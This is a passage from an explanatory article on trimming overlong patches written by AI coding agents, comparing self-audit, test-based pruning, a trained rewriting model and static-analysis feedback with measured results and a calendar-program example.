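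### Deleting unneeded blocks afterwards

A contributor who can't retrain a model can still clean up its patch. Goel and colleagues tried two cleanup methods on patches that had already passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Neither method uses those tests, which wouldn't exist for a new issue.

In a self-audit, the model that wrote the patch, or a close relative, sees the issue and the patch, and has to justify every block or drop it. In pruning, a program reverts one block, runs the agent's own tests and the project's existing ones, and leaves the block out if they all pass. It then tries the next block, but never removes the last remaining block of code. Goel and colleagues judged the deletions by their stricter check, which also uses the developers' version. They report two measures:

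```
precision = unneeded blocks removed / all blocks removed
recall    = unneeded blocks removed / all unneeded blocks
```

The self-audit had a precision of 65.7% and a recall of 35.5%. For pruning, the figures were 46.3% and 67.3%.

Suppose an agent adds email reminders to the calendar program in ten blocks of code. Seven are needed, including one for events that run past midnight, which the issue mentions but no test covers. The unneeded blocks write a log message, let users change the subject line, and check for an empty title. At the measured rates, we would expect roughly this:

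| | Self-audit | Pruning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unneeded blocks removed, out of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Needed blocks removed, out of 7 | 1 in every second patch | 2 |

Pruning would delete the midnight block, because every test passes without it. It could also keep the subject-line option if the agent had written a test for it. In a simulation covering nearly all the patches, the agents' own tests protected 23% of the unneeded blocks from deletion.

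When models audit their own patches, they can consider the issue as well as the tests. Among blocks that weren't needed to pass the benchmark's tests, models dropped 40.5% of those that added behaviour absent from the developers' version, but only 14.7% of those that matched the developers' behaviour. They evidently have some sense of what the issue asked for, though they keep most of the unneeded code.

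After pruning, 89.1% of the patches still passed the benchmark's tests, compared with 98.2% of the rechecked patches after the self-audit. The 89.1% figure covers 2,495 patches, but pruning could not change 1,468 of them because they had only one block of code. If those all still passed, the roughly 270 failures came from the other 1,027, so pruning broke more than a quarter of the patches it could have changed. Pruning also didn't apply to most patches, usually because the agent had left no test command that could run on its own.

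Deleting only the blocks that both methods reject is safer but finds less, with a precision of 67.7%, about the same as the self-audit, and a recall of 27.1%. Stopping an agent as soon as its own tests pass hardly helps either. In patches that agents had kept editing after that point, stopping early raised necessity precision only from 0.700 to 0.710.

### Rewriting the patch

Deletion can't shorten a block that is needed but too long. Luo and colleagues trained a separate model, based on Qwen3.5-27B, to rewrite finished patches. Its 5,540 training examples each pair a long patch with a shorter one. The researchers made many of these pairs by having GPT-5.2 bloat a developer's concise fix, for instance by adding needless helpers or rebuilding a utility that the project already had.

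They applied the model to patches from four repair systems, and compared it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received the same material but no special training. Sizes are changed lines relative to the developers' fixes:

| System | Size before | Size after | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Solved after Sonnet's rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agentless | +18% | −10% | 254 | 258 | 215 |
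| SWE-agent | +691% | +25% | 333 | 357 | 303 |
| Moatless | +133% | +5% | 354 | 350 | 310 |
| OpenHands | +127% | −3% | 359 | 363 | 330 |

Sonnet also made the patches much shorter, bringing those from OpenHands to within 8% of the size of the developers' own patches. Prompts can therefore reduce the size of patches to whole projects, at least when the prompt comes after the fix. With this prompt, however, each system lost 29 to 44 solved tasks.

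The trained model also broke 93 of the 1,300 patches that had worked, but the total number of working patches rose because it repaired 121 that had failed. Those repairs raised the benchmark score, but they don't help a contributor whose patch already works and who faces about a 7% chance of breaking it. The model may also have memorized some of the repairs, since solutions to SWE-bench Verified have leaked into training data. Keeping the original patch whenever the new version fails the tests avoids the losses, but Luo and colleagues used the benchmark's tests for this.

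Some of the reduction may come from removing tests, because the model learned from SWE-bench's developer fixes, which contain no tests. At least 43 of SWE-agent's successful patches contained tests or scripts for reproducing the bug.

Still, this is the only one of these clean-up methods that could plausibly remove the second date parser, because its training included patches that rebuild existing utilities. In one of Luo's examples, it merged four nearly identical branches into a single loop. But the model receives only the code the repair system passes to it. If that code doesn't include `read_date`, the model can tidy the new parser but can't replace it. Luo and colleagues measured size and complexity but didn't count how many duplicates the rewriting removed.

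### Feedback from static analysis

A static analyser checks code without running it and warns about known bad patterns. Tran and colleagues tested whether its warnings could improve code as a model writes it. They chose 50 C++ functions with at least one efficiency warning each, removed the bodies, and had a coding agent write them again three times under each of three conditions. The new functions averaged 1.26 warnings with no feedback, 1.22 with general advice about quality, and 1.12 with feedback about the particular kinds of warning.

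The last figure is 11.1% below the result without feedback, a difference of only seven warnings across 50 functions. A combined score for speed and memory use rose from 0.294 to 0.385. A score of 0.5 means equal to the original function, so even with specific feedback, the new functions tended to be less efficient than the originals.

The targeted warnings cover problems such as needless copying of data in memory, but not the length of a patch or whether an existing function already does the same job. The same approach might work with a clone detector, which could report the new function's closest match in the project before the agent submits its patch. To catch a type 4 clone like the second date parser, the detector would have to compare what the functions do.

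### What to do about the calendar patch

These remedies would probably affect the calendar patch as follows:

| Remedy | Twelve lines that skip past events | Second date parser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking for the smallest change, or training for it | The agent is less likely to write them | Little effect unless the agent finds `read_date` |
| Self-audit | The model drops them perhaps two times in five | It stays, because the model sees only the issue and the patch |
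| Pruning | They go, unless the agent wrote a test for them | It stays, because the import fails without it |
| Rewriting by a trained model | They probably go | It goes only if the model sees `read_date` |
| Efficiency warnings | They stay | It stays |

To avoid the second parser, the agent has to look for existing code before it writes any. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) describes such a procedure for building software from reusable pieces. The model lists the requirements, requests a suitable piece of code for each one, and writes new code only where nothing fits. Its instructions also forbid choosing an unrelated piece just to increase reuse. For the calendar fix, one requirement would be to turn text into a date, and a search for that could find `read_date`.

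A contributor can ask for something similar in ordinary words: "Before you write a new function, search the project for one that does the job and tell me what you found. Then make the smallest change that fixes the issue." Nobody has tested this exact wording, but it takes almost no effort, and the contributor can check the agent's answer. A self-audit also takes little effort, but a person should make the final decision, since about a third of the blocks that models drop are needed. Contributors who try pruning should compare each deleted block with the issue, because tests can still pass after something the user asked for has been removed.

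Maintainers can make existing functions easier to find. In the reuse experiment by Ma and colleagues, an agent called far more of its own earlier functions when the task description listed them and encouraged it to use them. Maintainers could put a short list of shared functions in the project instructions file that many coding agents read before they start. For the calendar program, one line might be enough: "To turn text into a date, call `read_date` from `planner.dates`."
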